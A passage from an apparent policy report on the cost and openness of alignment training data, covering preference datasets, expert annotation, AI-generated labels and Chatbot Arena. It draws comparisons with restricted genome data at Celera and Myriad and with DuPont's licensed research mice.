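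Other developers mostly kept their data private. Meta disclosed that it had trained Llama 2 on more than a million comparisons and Llama 3 on ten million demonstrations and preference examples combined. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta gave little further detail. Lambert reports that frontier companies now regard human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Bai and colleagues also warned that companies might build alignment data from users' conversations and then cite privacy as a reason not to share the data. Something close to this has happened. Citing leaked documents, Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the prompts can contain sensitive personal information. OpenAI would have difficulty publishing judgements of those conversations even if it wanted to.

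Anthropic released HH-RLHF before its first Claude model, and its priorities have also changed since then. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that the company had discussed spending over $1 billion on simulated environments in the following year. The 2022 position no longer describes how frontier companies treat most of their training data. They are more willing to publish tests than training data, though a few other companies still release preference data.

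### The open datasets

After HH-RLHF, the next large public collection was OpenAssistant, for which volunteers wrote and rated conversations in 35 languages. PRISM (Kirk et al., 2024) recorded participants' backgrounds along with their ratings, so researchers can study how preferences differ between people. Nvidia has released three generations of HelpSteer data. Meta's Community Alignment compares preferences across countries, and the website Chatbot Arena has published some of its visitors' votes.

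| Dataset | Date | Size | Annotators | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | About 169,000 comparisons | Crowdworkers | MIT |
| OpenAssistant | 2023 | About 161,000 messages | Over 13,500 volunteers | Apache 2.0 |
| HelpSteer | 2023 | About 37,000 rated answers | 200 paid annotators | CC BY 4.0 |
| PRISM | 2024 | 8,011 conversations | 1,500 people from 75 countries | CC BY for human text; non-commercial for model answers |
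| HelpSteer2 | 2024 | 10,681 pairs of answers | About 1,000 paid Americans | CC BY 4.0 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | Over 40,000 comparisons | Paid annotators, including specialists | CC BY 4.0 |
| Community Alignment | 2025 | Almost 200,000 comparisons | People in five countries | CC BY 4.0 |
| Chatbot Arena release | 2025 | About 140,000 votes | Visitors to the website | CC BY for prompts; developers' terms for model answers |

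All of these licences allow academic research. The bigger problem is that the older sets compare answers from models much weaker than today's. To measure how much the choice of data matters, Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on four of the sets. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a model picks the better of two answers.

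| Training data | Correct choices on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% |
| OpenAssistant | 79.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9% |
| HelpSteer | 66.1% |

The smallest dataset, HelpSteer2, did best. Its ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity may be part of the reason, since they carry more information than a simple choice between answers, but the first HelpSteer has similar ratings and did worst. Compared with the first, HelpSteer2 had answers from stronger models, at least three annotators for each answer instead of one, and heavy filtering, which removed about half of all the annotations. The ranking also depends on the benchmark. On a group of older preference tests, HH-RLHF scored 68.8% and HelpSteer2 scored 66.5%.

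Researchers with small budgets may not need hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Bai and colleagues found that doubling the data raised a reward model's accuracy by only about one percentage point. But careful annotation is still expensive. Nvidia discarded half the ratings it collected for HelpSteer2 and kept three for each of the 21,362 answers, so it must have paid for roughly 128,000. Even at $1 each, they would cost more than most academic groups could spend on one dataset.

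HelpSteer2 also leaves out some important kinds of use. Wang and colleagues removed non-English prompts and those containing code because the annotators spoke English and weren't programmers. HelpSteer3 added both. None of these datasets offers much information about agents that work for hours in someone's files.

### Tests written by experts

OpenAI has published two large sets of expert work. For HealthBench, released in May 2025, 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries wrote 48,562 grading criteria for 5,000 health conversations. For GDPval, released that September, professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as legal briefs and engineering drawings. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks and kept the others private.

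These sets are valuable to alignment researchers because each criterion records what a professional considers important. A researcher can use HealthBench to check whether a model hides its uncertainty from a worried patient, without hiring doctors. GDPval tasks take an expert seven hours on average, so the 220 public ones represent about 1,540 hours of professional work.

OpenAI built the public GDPval tasks as tests, and they don't show what experts wrote for OpenAI's training data. A researcher can't use them to find out whether OpenAI's annotators rewarded overconfidence, for example. Keeping some of GDPval private is still reasonable, because leaked tests lose their value.

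Public substitutes exist for simulated tasks as well. The start-up Prime Intellect runs an open hub of environments and pays bounties for new ones. The environments draw on existing benchmarks, textbook questions and AI research problems. They suit experiments on training methods better than studies of ordinary office work.

### Who gets the votes from Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena could have solved the problem of expensive annotation. Unpaid visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses a Bradley–Terry calculation like the one above to rank the models. By mid-2025, visitors had cast over three million votes.

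*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that these votes mostly benefited large companies. Developers see the prompts that visitors send to their models, so a company with more models in more contests collects more data. The paper estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Some companies could also test several versions privately and publish only the best score, and Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

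Singh and colleagues measured the value of Arena data by training a model on mixtures with different shares of it. On a test made from Arena prompts, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. Much of the gain probably came from learning what Arena's visitors ask and like, because the model showed no similar improvement on a test of general knowledge.

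The site's operators rejected the charge of unfairness. They said they invited every developer to submit more models, and that a company wasn't being mistreated if it chose to submit fewer. Many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. The operators' reply is reasonable for developers, but it doesn't help researchers who have no model to enter. They have only the published votes, less than a twentieth of the total.

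### What a small expert study would cost

Outsiders who buy expert judgements compete with some of the best-funded companies in the world. ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and simulated environments in 2025, rising to $8 billion in 2030. Surge AI and Mercor are two of the main suppliers. According to Contrary Research, Surge has more than a million annotators and experts, and contracts with most of the leading AI companies.

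Mercor is growing quickly. In November, its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Earlier in the year, it bought a company that had recreated hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI"数据工厂"* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, puts Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models, and about two-thirds of it went to contractors.

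Pay for AI trainers varies widely. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* gives a national average of $31 an hour in early 2026, based on job listings. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor claims an average of $86 an hour on its own platform. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertised $400 an hour for attorneys.

Suppose an alignment researcher wants to know whether a reward model prefers legal advice that sounds confident to advice that is correct. The researcher collects 500 pairs of answers and has three experts judge each pair. At 20 minutes per judgement, that takes 500 hours. If a supplier passes two-thirds of the fee on to its experts, as Mercor does, the client pays $1.50 for every dollar of wages. The last column covers the case where half the work has to be thrown away and replaced, as with HelpSteer2.

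| Annotators | Hourly pay | Total pay | Price from a supplier | If half is discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | $31 | $15,500 | $23,000 | $47,000 |
| Mercor's average | $86 | $43,000 | $65,000 | $129,000 |
| Highly paid lawyers | $400 | $200,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |

For comparison, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a large public funder, offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million, or roughly $65,000 to $1.3 million. The amount in the middle row would use up at least one of the smallest grants. The amount in the bottom row would cover 10 to 20 of the training runs in *Deep Ignorance*, which filtered hazardous biology out of pretraining text.

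The study's precision would also be modest. With 500 pairs, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. Halving that margin would require four times as many pairs.

A researcher can reduce these costs. A university can avoid the supplier's share by recruiting lawyers directly, and some professionals would probably accept less than $400 an hour for work in the public interest. Law students could judge the easier cases. But these savings take time to organise, and Barber and Denain's interviewees said that managing experts and checking their work was harder than finding them.

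Small customers may also struggle to get a supplier's attention. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one and says suppliers favour clients with large budgets or famous names. The first weeks of such a contract are mostly calibration, and the buyer often has to discard much of the early work. A university may get only one contract, while a company with several a year can learn from its mistakes.

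Simulated tasks cost even more. Barber and Denain report $200 to $2,000 a task, so 500 tasks would cost $100,000 to $1 million. A simple copy of a website adds about $20,000, and a good copy of a product such as Slack adds about $300,000. Prices in China are similar. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, or roughly $150 to $440, for a record of a user's actions, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of work.

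Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. The contracts that Surge and Mercor sign with AI companies aren't public, so we don't know how much of their work is exclusive. Mercor advertises "off-the-shelf data", which suggests it sells some datasets more than once. 硅星人 also reports exclusive buyouts in China.

When suppliers sell tasks non-exclusively, a university can buy the same ones as a frontier company, but it may not be allowed to publish them. Lambert warns that suppliers' standard contracts often prohibit open release. A supplier can't easily resell a task that anyone can download, so it would probably charge at least the exclusive price for permission to publish. If the university can't publish the tasks, other researchers can't check its study against the data, and the next group has to pay for them again.

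### Labels written by AI models

Lambert puts the cost of an AI judgement at under one cent and of a human one at $1 to more than $10. At that price, a frontier model would judge the 1,500 comparisons in the legal example for less than $15. Cheap AI judgements have made research on preference training possible for many groups that could not have paid for human labels. UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset from 2023, contains GPT-4's ratings of about 256,000 answers.

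AI-generated labels often work well. In the RewardBench results that Wang and colleagues collected, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained partly on GPT-4's output, scored 90.8%, while a much larger Llama model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%. This shows that AI judgements can produce a strong reward model, although the two models differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Lambert also cites studies in which the best results came from sending difficult cases to people and the rest to a model.

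Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested what happens when an AI judge overrules existing labels. They used HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. In one version of each dataset, they reversed every preference that GPT-4o disagreed with. In another, they removed the pairs where most of six reward models disagreed with the label. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each version and scored its answers with a separate reward model.

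| Dataset | Original labels | Labels reversed by GPT-4o | Disputed pairs removed by the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 5.77 | 7.29 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.99 | 4.25 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 5.75 | 8.48 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 5.30 | 6.83 |

Reversing labels based on a single AI judge's verdict made every dataset worse, especially HelpSteer2, whose human labels had been checked the most. Removing the pairs that the panel disputed improved all four datasets. A cautious researcher might therefore use several AI judges to find doubtful labels, but not let any one of them replace a person's judgement.

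The same study also had GPT-4o compare answers from the retrained models with answers from the originals. GPT-4o rated the models trained on its own reversed labels as equal or better in 52% to 63% of cases, although the reward model scored them lower. Ties count in these models' favour, so the figures are weaker than they look. Even so, a researcher who uses one model both to write labels and to judge the results may not notice that something has gone wrong.

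Lambert summarises the choice between human and AI feedback as one between noise and bias. People disagree with one another and make careless mistakes, many of which average out over a large sample. An AI judge is more consistent, but its mistakes are systematic. For example, language models tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models, and collecting more labels from the same judge doesn't remove that bias.

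AI labels are good enough for comparing two training algorithms or studying how an assistant exploits a flawed reward, but not for finding the flaws that human judges introduce. They are also risky where a model's errors are too subtle for another model to detect. In the legal example, an AI judge may favor the same confident tone as the reward model, in which case the study would miss the problem.

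Outsiders also face a legal restriction, because the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers to use their models' outputs to develop competing models. Wang and colleagues explain that this often limits datasets such as UltraFeedback to academic or non-commercial use. To avoid such restrictions in HelpSteer2, they took users' prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people shared ChatGPT conversations, and replaced ChatGPT's answers with answers from one of Nvidia's own models.

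The terms matter less to a university that only wants to score answers, because scoring doesn't create a competing model. They become a problem when researchers train a model on the labels and want to release it publicly. Using an open-weight judge can avoid this problem. DeepSeek's licence for R1, for example, explicitly allows people to train other models on R1's outputs. Another group can also repeat the labelling years later with the same open weights, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts.

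### Feedback as a commercial asset

Bai and colleagues' results reveal a difficulty with the proposal to keep alignment data apart from commercial data. Their feedback training made the larger models more helpful and less harmful, but it also improved their programming and most of their scores on general tests. Because the same comparisons made the assistant both safer and a better product, a company that published its current data would be helping its competitors. An expert rubric for legal work is even more obviously valuable to them.

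Some feedback, such as judgements about whether a model admits a mistake or reports that it didn't finish a task, probably helps alignment researchers more than it helps a rival's sales. The two uses can't be fully separated, though, because customers also want an honest assistant.

Companies differ in how much they would lose by releasing their data. Nvidia sells chips to developers and benefits when more of them can train good models, which may explain why it pays for data and gives it away. Secrecy is also incomplete, because rival companies hire the same suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI companies spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms.

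The commercial argument for keeping data private is much weaker for old data. Preference data work best when they compare answers from the model being trained, so they lose much of their value once the developer moves on to a new one. Simulated tasks lose much of their value once models can solve them reliably. A company could publish both a year or two later without much weakening its competitive position, if its contracts allowed it and the prompts didn't come from private conversations. Outsiders would still be behind, but they could examine what annotators had rewarded in a model that millions of people had used.

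## What happened when human genome data were restricted?

If an AI company published its preference data two years late, outsiders would lose two years of research on them. Genetics provides some evidence of how much harm such a delay can do. From 2001 to 2003, the company Celera restricted access to about 1,700 human genes it had sequenced, although it was publicly known that a government-backed project would soon resequence them and release the results for free. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, the economist Heidi Williams (2010) used this episode to measure how much later research the restrictions prevented.

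A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries instructions for making a protein. Sequencing it means reading the order of its chemical units, called bases. The human genome has about three billion bases. Once researchers know a gene's sequence, they can look for variants that cause disease, and companies can develop tests for those variants.

### The 24-hour rule

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with American government funding, and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, later became another main funder. Biologists at the time normally released data only when they published a paper. In 1992 the American funders required laboratories to release data within six months of producing them, which left time to check for errors and apply for patents.

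*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the much stricter rule that followed to research on a worm, *C. elegans*. Biologists who studied the worm had shared unfinished maps of its genome for years so that the many laboratories working on it would not duplicate each other's work. John Sulston in England and Robert Waterston in the United States, who led the worm sequencing, extended this habit to DNA sequences. By 1995 they aimed to put new worm and human sequences online every day.

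In February 1996, about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda to plan the sequencing of the remaining 99% of the human genome. Sulston and Waterston proposed that large centres automatically release every assembled stretch longer than 1,000 bases, preferably daily, and send finished sequences to public databases immediately. The attendees adopted the proposal, which became known as the Bermuda Principles, or the 24-hour rule.

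Daily release of sequence data helped laboratories avoid sequencing the same region twice and showed which ones were falling behind. It also kept the largest centres from exploiting sequences before others saw them, and it made broad patents harder to get, because a published sequence no longer counts as new. Contreras (2010), in *Bermuda's Legacy*, identifies two further concerns that have shaped genome data policy: protecting the people whose DNA is in the databases, and preserving scientists' right to publish first on data they produced.

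Some leading scientists opposed the rule. Maynard Olson, who had mapped the yeast genome, favoured open data but boycotted the meeting. He argued that a laboratory needs more than 24 hours to check whether its machines are working. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, who worked at a nonprofit sequencing institute, accepted that some centres might choose nightly release but objected to imposing it on all of them. Official reports called the vote in Bermuda unanimous, though Olson doubted that even a majority had agreed.

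Governments had a different objection. American law gave inventors a year after publication to apply for a patent, but many other countries allowed no such delay. Daily release could therefore prevent German, French or Japanese researchers from getting patents that Americans could still get.

### How funders enforced it

Most of the scientists in Bermuda had no authority to bind their funders. The rule gained force when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, which together paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing, made rapid release a condition of their sequencing grants in 1996. The NIH couldn't forbid patents, because the Bayh-Dole Act lets universities patent inventions they make with federal money. Instead, it warned grantees that it would watch for patent applications covering large blocks of raw sequence.

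The project also rewarded centres for releasing their data. From 1997, a centre could reserve only about three times as much of the genome for itself as it had released the year before, so a centre that held back its data would soon have less to work on.

Germany's research ministry let scientists keep data confidential for up to six months, then gave a group of drug companies three months of privileged access. In March 1997, American officials warned that this policy would put Germany outside the Human Genome Project. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing, threatened to refuse a grant of nearly $12 million unless he could publish immediately. By early 1998, the ministry had exempted its human sequencing centres from the policy. The ministry later found no patents that it could trace to the companies' early access.

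Japan received a similar letter in 1998 and complied through an unwritten understanding between officials and scientists. China joined in 1999 on the condition that it follow the rule.

Laboratories often missed the 24-hour target. A month before the Bermuda meeting, Sulston's own centre posted data weekly, and some centres posted only quarterly in 1997. Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that daily release was partly an aspiration and that release before publication was the more important change.

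Early release also created disputes over credit, because anyone could download a sequence and publish an analysis before the people who had produced the sequence did. In 2000 the NIH's genome institute reserved the first broad analyses for the producers, while leaving others free to publish on particular genes. In 2003 the Wellcome Trust convened a meeting in Fort Lauderdale to settle the matter for later projects. The meeting extended the Bermuda approach to "community resource projects", whose main purpose is to produce data or materials for other scientists.

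The Fort Lauderdale meeting called for rapid rather than daily release. It asked producers to share data early and without restrictions, users to give the producers proper credit, and funders to pay for the necessary infrastructure. A 2009 meeting in Toronto extended early release to more kinds of genomic and protein data. The NIH has made rapid sharing a condition of many of its grants, but outside such grants the later rules have relied mostly on peer pressure.

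### Celera's terms

In May 1998, Venter and Adams announced that they were starting a company, later named Celera, to sequence the human genome faster and more cheaply than the public project. It would sell subscriptions to its database, patent some genes and release data every quarter. Francis Collins, who led the NIH's part of the public project, told Congress that nothing bound the company to its promise to release data and that its shareholders might change their minds. Celera never made the quarterly releases.

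The public project brought its completion date forward from 2005 to 2003. The two sides published draft genomes in February 2001, after which Celera stopped sequencing. Celera's draft included genes that the public project had not yet reached, and the company protected them by contract. Williams describes these terms:

| User | Terms | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Could view the data online or on a DVD after agreeing not to redistribute or commercialise them | Free |
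| Academic researchers | Could use the data for non-commercial research and publish the results | Free |
| Universities and nonprofits that wanted database access | Subscription | $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory |
| Drug companies | Subscription | $5 million to $15 million a year |
| Anyone developing a product | Separate licence from Celera | Negotiated |

According to Maxson Jones and colleagues, most users could get up to a million bases for free, a tiny fraction of the genome, and needed a subscription for more. Drug companies paid even though the data would soon be public. Venter explained that they "didn't want to wait for it."

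### What the restrictions cost

Williams identified 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced by 2001, about 6% of the 27,882 genes known when she did the study. The public project had resequenced all 1,682 by the end of 2003. For each gene, she counted the publications that connected it to a disease or other trait and checked whether a diagnostic test used it. She first compared Celera's genes with the 2,851 genes that the public project released in 2001.

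| Outcome by 2009 | Celera's genes | Public genes |
|---|---|---|
| Publications per gene since 2001 | 1.24 | 2.12 |
| At least tentative evidence of a link to a trait | 40.1% | 56.3% |
| Strong evidence of a link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

From these averages, Williams calculated how much research was missing. The two groups together had 4,533 genes and 8,118 publications. If Celera's genes had matched the public average of 2.116 publications, the total would have been

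$$4{,}533 \times 2.116 \approx 9{,}592$$

The difference is 1,474 publications, which she reports as around 1,400. The same method gives about 40 missing genetic tests.

These totals probably overstate the effect of the restrictions, because Celera's genes were less promising to begin with. Part of the public project had targeted medically important genes, such as the Huntington's disease gene, so Celera was more likely to sequence the others first. Scientists can study a gene's role in disease before anyone sequences it, so Williams measured each gene's initial promise by the number of publications about it from 1970 to 2000. Celera's genes had fewer publications in that period.

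When she adjusted for those earlier publications, the gap fell from 0.88 publications per gene to 0.33. Across all 1,682 genes, the smaller gap would mean about 550 missing publications, not 1,400. The gap in diagnostic tests also shrank, but less, from 2.3 percentage points to 1.4.

An adjustment like this can miss reasons for a gene's popularity that don't appear in old publications. Williams therefore also followed each gene from 2001 to 2009 to see how research changed when the public project released it, since that date changed the gene's availability but not its medical importance. While Celera's restrictions lasted, a gene had about 0.11 fewer publications a year. The average for all genes was 0.24. Research increased in the first year after release and stayed higher.

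The remaining comparison used only Celera's genes. The public project resequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier publications didn't predict which genes were resequenced first. The two groups soon had similar numbers of new publications each year, but the genes released in 2003 remained less likely to have a known link to a trait through the end of the study. The results are consistent with scientists having lost a year of research for each extra year of restriction and never making it up.

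Williams summarises the overall loss as 20% to 30%, which is a rough middle range because the estimates vary with the outcome and the method. Adjusting for earlier publications gives a fall of about 15% in publications and 23% in diagnostic tests, while following genes over time gives a fall of about 45% in publications. All the methods show a fall, and this agreement is more persuasive than any one figure.

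The study has two important limits. Scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on other genes instead, in which case the measured drop is larger than the drop in total research. The study also doesn't show whether the world would have been better off without Celera. Many observers credit the company's entry with speeding up the public project, and getting the whole genome sooner could easily outweigh two years of restrictions on 6% of its genes. Celera might never have entered without the prospect of selling data. Williams suggests that a government could have paid the company a lump sum to release its sequences, which would have rewarded the work without restricting use of the data.

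### Why free academic use wasn't enough

Celera let academics use its data without charge for non-commercial work, but research still fell, probably partly because scientists were unsure what the contract allowed. One scientist told Williams that she didn't know whether the ban on redistribution prevented her from sharing the data with her own graduate students. Many biologists also hoped their research would lead to a product, and it wasn't clear when academic work became commercial.

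Companies had trouble negotiating licences with Celera. It seems to have settled terms mostly after a customer had made a discovery, when the customer had already spent its research budget and was in a weak bargaining position. To get a licence, the customer also had to reveal its idea to Celera, which was developing its own genetic products. Some firms may have avoided Celera's genes because they expected these problems.

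### Patents on published genes

*How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2015) found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later publications, drug trials or diagnostic tests. This is very different from the Celera result, even though a patent also lets its owner exclude others, and for much longer than Celera's two years.

Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. The two groups had attracted similar amounts of research before the applications. Comparing patented genes with all unpatented genes would have been misleading, because companies tend to patent the most promising genes, which researchers were already studying more than others before the patents.

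They also used differences between patent examiners. Some examiners approve more applications than others, and applications are assigned almost at random within a given year and type of technology. Getting a lenient examiner therefore makes a patent more likely for reasons unrelated to the gene's value. This method gave less precise estimates than comparing successful and unsuccessful applications, but it supported the same conclusion.

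Sampat and Williams think the contrast with Celera may come from disclosure. A patent application had to include the gene's exact sequence, so researchers could read it whether or not the patent was granted. They could begin work at once and deal with a licence later, if they ever had a product. Celera's users had to accept a contract before seeing the data.

This explanation is plausible, but neither study tests it directly. The sequences were public whether or not the patent application succeeded, so the patent study can't show what would have happened if they had been secret. Researchers may instead have put off work on Celera's genes because they knew the data would soon be free, whereas few would wait for a patent to expire. But Williams found no burst of postponed publications when Celera's restrictions ended.

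Surveys of academic biomedical researchers by Walsh, Cho and Cohen provide some further support. Williams cites them as evidence that scientists change projects when they can't get the inputs they need, including data and software. These scientists still publish, but on different questions.

The finding on patents conflicts with a well-known argument. In 1998 the legal scholars Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg warned that gene patents could create an "anticommons", a resource that people use too little because too many owners can each block its use. A company that wanted to test 50 patented genes at once might need 50 licences, and a single refusal could stop the product.

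This worry had some basis. *Sorry you asked?* (Cook-Deegan, Geary and colleagues, 2024) reports 3,317 American patents with claims that covered any of 27 genes commonly tested for inherited cancer risk. Even if the average effect of patents was near zero, they could still have seriously obstructed work on a few genes, especially where one owner refused to license and sued its rivals.

### Myriad's private database

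Myriad Genetics held patents on BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes in which some variants greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. By 1998 it had driven its commercial competitors out of the American market with warning letters and two lawsuits. The price of its full test rose from $2,400 to about $4,100 by 2013, while the cost of sequencing DNA fell sharply.

On 13 June 2013, the US Supreme Court ruled that nobody can patent a DNA sequence found in nature, even after isolating it in a laboratory. By noon that day, two rivals of the patent holder had announced BRCA tests. According to Cook-Deegan and colleagues, the number of tests covering BRCA1 and BRCA2 along with other genes grew more than tenfold between January 2014 and March 2018. For these two genes, patents seem to have kept useful products off the market.

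The ruling didn't affect Myriad's database of variants. As the only major American provider of BRCA testing, Myriad had received almost all of the country's samples, along with information on which variants occurred in families with cancer. It stopped sharing most of these data with public databases in late 2004 and kept them as a trade secret. Robert Cook-Deegan, quoted in *Our Shared Code* (2013), pointed out that trade secrets "don't expire like patents do".

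The database was valuable because sequencing a patient's genes is easier than interpreting them. *Big Data Sharing* (2018) reports estimates that interpreting a complete genome costs ten times as much as sequencing it. A laboratory that finds a rare variant needs to know whether other people with it developed cancer. Myriad claimed that only 3% of its tests found a variant it couldn't interpret, compared with about 20% at most European laboratories. Myriad was expanding into Europe at the time and had an interest in advertising the difference.

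Once rivals could sell the test, they had good reason to pool their results, because none of them could match Myriad's database alone. Public collections of BRCA variants had existed since 1995, but in 2015 most rare variants appeared in only one of the five main American and European databases, some of which charged for access. An international group of geneticists set up BRCA Exchange to combine these databases, and many laboratories also contributed to ClinVar, an American government database that covers all human genes.

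BRCA Exchange listed 11,923 variants when it opened in October 2016, fewer than Myriad had. It had over 66,000 by May 2021, according to *Challenges to Building a Gene Variant Commons to Assess Hereditary Cancer Risk* (2021), and 72,467 by March 2024. Laboratories anywhere can consult it for free.

The public collection may be less informative than Myriad's despite its size. Many variants on such lists still have no clear interpretation, and researchers may need patients' records to settle difficult cases. ClinVar gives each laboratory's judgement of a variant but leaves out individual cases to protect privacy. *Consistency of BRCA1 and BRCA2 Variant Classifications Among Clinical Diagnostic Laboratories* (2017) found that laboratories rarely disagreed in ways that would affect treatment. But only two of the laboratories it studied, GeneDx and Invitae, published the evidence behind their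 judgements in ClinVar.

The older data also came largely from families with a history of cancer. *BRCA Challenge* (2018), an account of the project behind BRCA Exchange, reports that results from the wider population have begun to change estimates of risk. A large private database can therefore give skewed estimates, just as a public one can, if the people in it don't represent the wider population.

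### Where the comparison with AI data holds and fails

Celera's terms resemble those of many websites, which permit non-commercial copying but leave researchers unsure what counts as non-commercial. The fall in research on Celera's genes suggests that such terms can discourage academics even when access is free or cheap. A laboratory subscription cost $15,000, far less than Google pays for Reddit posts. An AI company or publisher that wants to help researchers should therefore probably lower its price and also state plainly that researchers may share the data with students and publish their results.

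One extra year of restriction had a lasting effect on genetics research, and outsiders might likewise not make up the lost time if AI companies delayed the release of preference data. A delayed release would still be much better than none. Delay could do more harm than in genetics, because a gene is just as worth studying two years later, while a chatbot may have few users left by then.

The genome cases also show that a company's voluntary promise to share data guarantees little. Celera dropped its plan for quarterly releases, and Myriad shared its variants for years and then stopped. Similarly, Anthropic argued early on for sharing alignment data but didn't publish most of its later training data.

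The comparison is weakest on whether outsiders can replace what a company withholds. The public project could sequence Celera's genes again because the same genes are in everyone's cells. Different kinds of AI data vary in this respect:

| AI data | Closest genome case | Can outsiders replace them? |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages that now block crawlers | Celera's genes | Partly, from old copies and from other sites that repeat the information |
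| Expert annotation | Celera's genes | Often, if they can pay experts to do similar work |
| Usage data | Myriad's variants | Only with conversations from other users, or from users who donate their own copies |

Nobody can collect a company's user conversations again. Each was between a particular person and a particular version of a model, and repeating it later would produce a different exchange. A public project can recruit new volunteers, as WildChat did, but their conversations won't show what happened in the original ones. Myriad's rivals had an easier task, because a rare variant has the same sequence in every patient who carries it, and new patients keep arriving.

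A public reference genome also remains useful once it is finished, whereas a public chat collection starts to go out of date immediately. Models change and people find new uses for them, so somebody has to keep paying to update the collection.

Celera had exclusive control of only 6% of known genes, which left researchers plenty of others to study, whereas AI companies hold nearly all the conversations with their own models. Williams also measured publications and tests in another field, so her 20% to 30% estimate isn't a forecast for alignment research. The number of alignment papers might not fall if researchers switched to open models and artificial prompts. But switching would leave their questions about deployed chatbots unanswered, whereas a geneticist who moves to another gene may learn something just as useful about disease.

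Privacy is less of an obstacle to publishing a reference genome than to publishing conversations. ClinVar is a closer parallel, because it shares conclusions about variants without patients' records, much as Anthropic's pilot shared descriptions of conversations without the conversations. In both cases, outsiders cannot easily check the judgements behind the summary.

The Bermuda rule also depended on unusually powerful funders. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust could insist on early release because they paid for nearly all the sequencing, and foreign laboratories wanted to stay in the project. Public funders of alignment research can set the same condition for their grantees, but the grantees don't hold the conversation logs. Frontier AI companies hold them, and they could refuse a similar demand because most of their money comes from investors and customers.

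## What happened when other research data were closed or reopened?

In the late 1990s the NIH persuaded DuPont, an American chemical company that didn't depend on NIH grants, to relax its restrictions on research with two kinds of genetically engineered mice. The effect on later research is unusually well measured. Access to satellite images, virus sequences and social media posts has changed in similar ways, though the evidence varies in quality.

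### DuPont's mice

Researchers study cancer and other diseases in mice with altered genes. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2008) describes three kinds. Knock-out mice lack a chosen gene, Oncomice carry an added gene that makes them prone to cancer, and in Cre-lox mice a gene is switched off only in certain tissues. The University of Utah never enforced its patent on knock-out mice against other researchers, but DuPont controlled the patents on Oncomice and Cre-lox mice and enforced them.

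Anyone receiving or passing on one of DuPont's mice needed a licence. The company demanded annual progress reports, limited exchanges between laboratories and claimed a share of the revenue from any product resulting from the research. Very few institutions signed. Some scientists exchanged mice informally, often in return for coauthorship. Building a new mouse took at least 18 months and could still infringe the patents.

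The NIH reached an agreement with DuPont on Cre-lox mice in July 1998 and on Oncomice a year later. Academics got a free licence, and DuPont gave up its claims on their later discoveries. The Jackson Laboratory, a nonprofit that breeds research mice, would supply the animals. It had already been distributing Oncomice in defiance of DuPont, so access changed more for Cre-lox mice.

To measure the effect, Murray and colleagues used the fact that each new mouse has an article describing it, which scientists normally cite when they use the mouse. They counted citations up to 2006 for 2,223 such articles, about a tenth of them on DuPont's mice. The rest concerned knock-out mice and mice with natural mutations, which the agreements didn't affect. Suppose citations to a Cre-lox article rise from 20 to 26 a year, while citations to a similar knock-out article rise from 20 to 22. The estimated effect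 of the agreement is then

$$\frac{26/20}{22/20} \approx 1.18$$

or an increase of 18%. Murray and colleagues made this kind of comparison across all the articles at once, adjusting for each article's usual citation rate, its age and the calendar year.

| Citations to articles on DuPont's mice | Change after the agreements |
|---|---|
| All citations | +21% |
| With a keyword new to research on that mouse | +25% |
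| With familiar keywords only | No clear change |
| In a journal that had not cited the article before | +24% |
| In a journal that had | No clear change |
| From an institution that had not cited the article before | +20% |
| From an institution that had | +14% |

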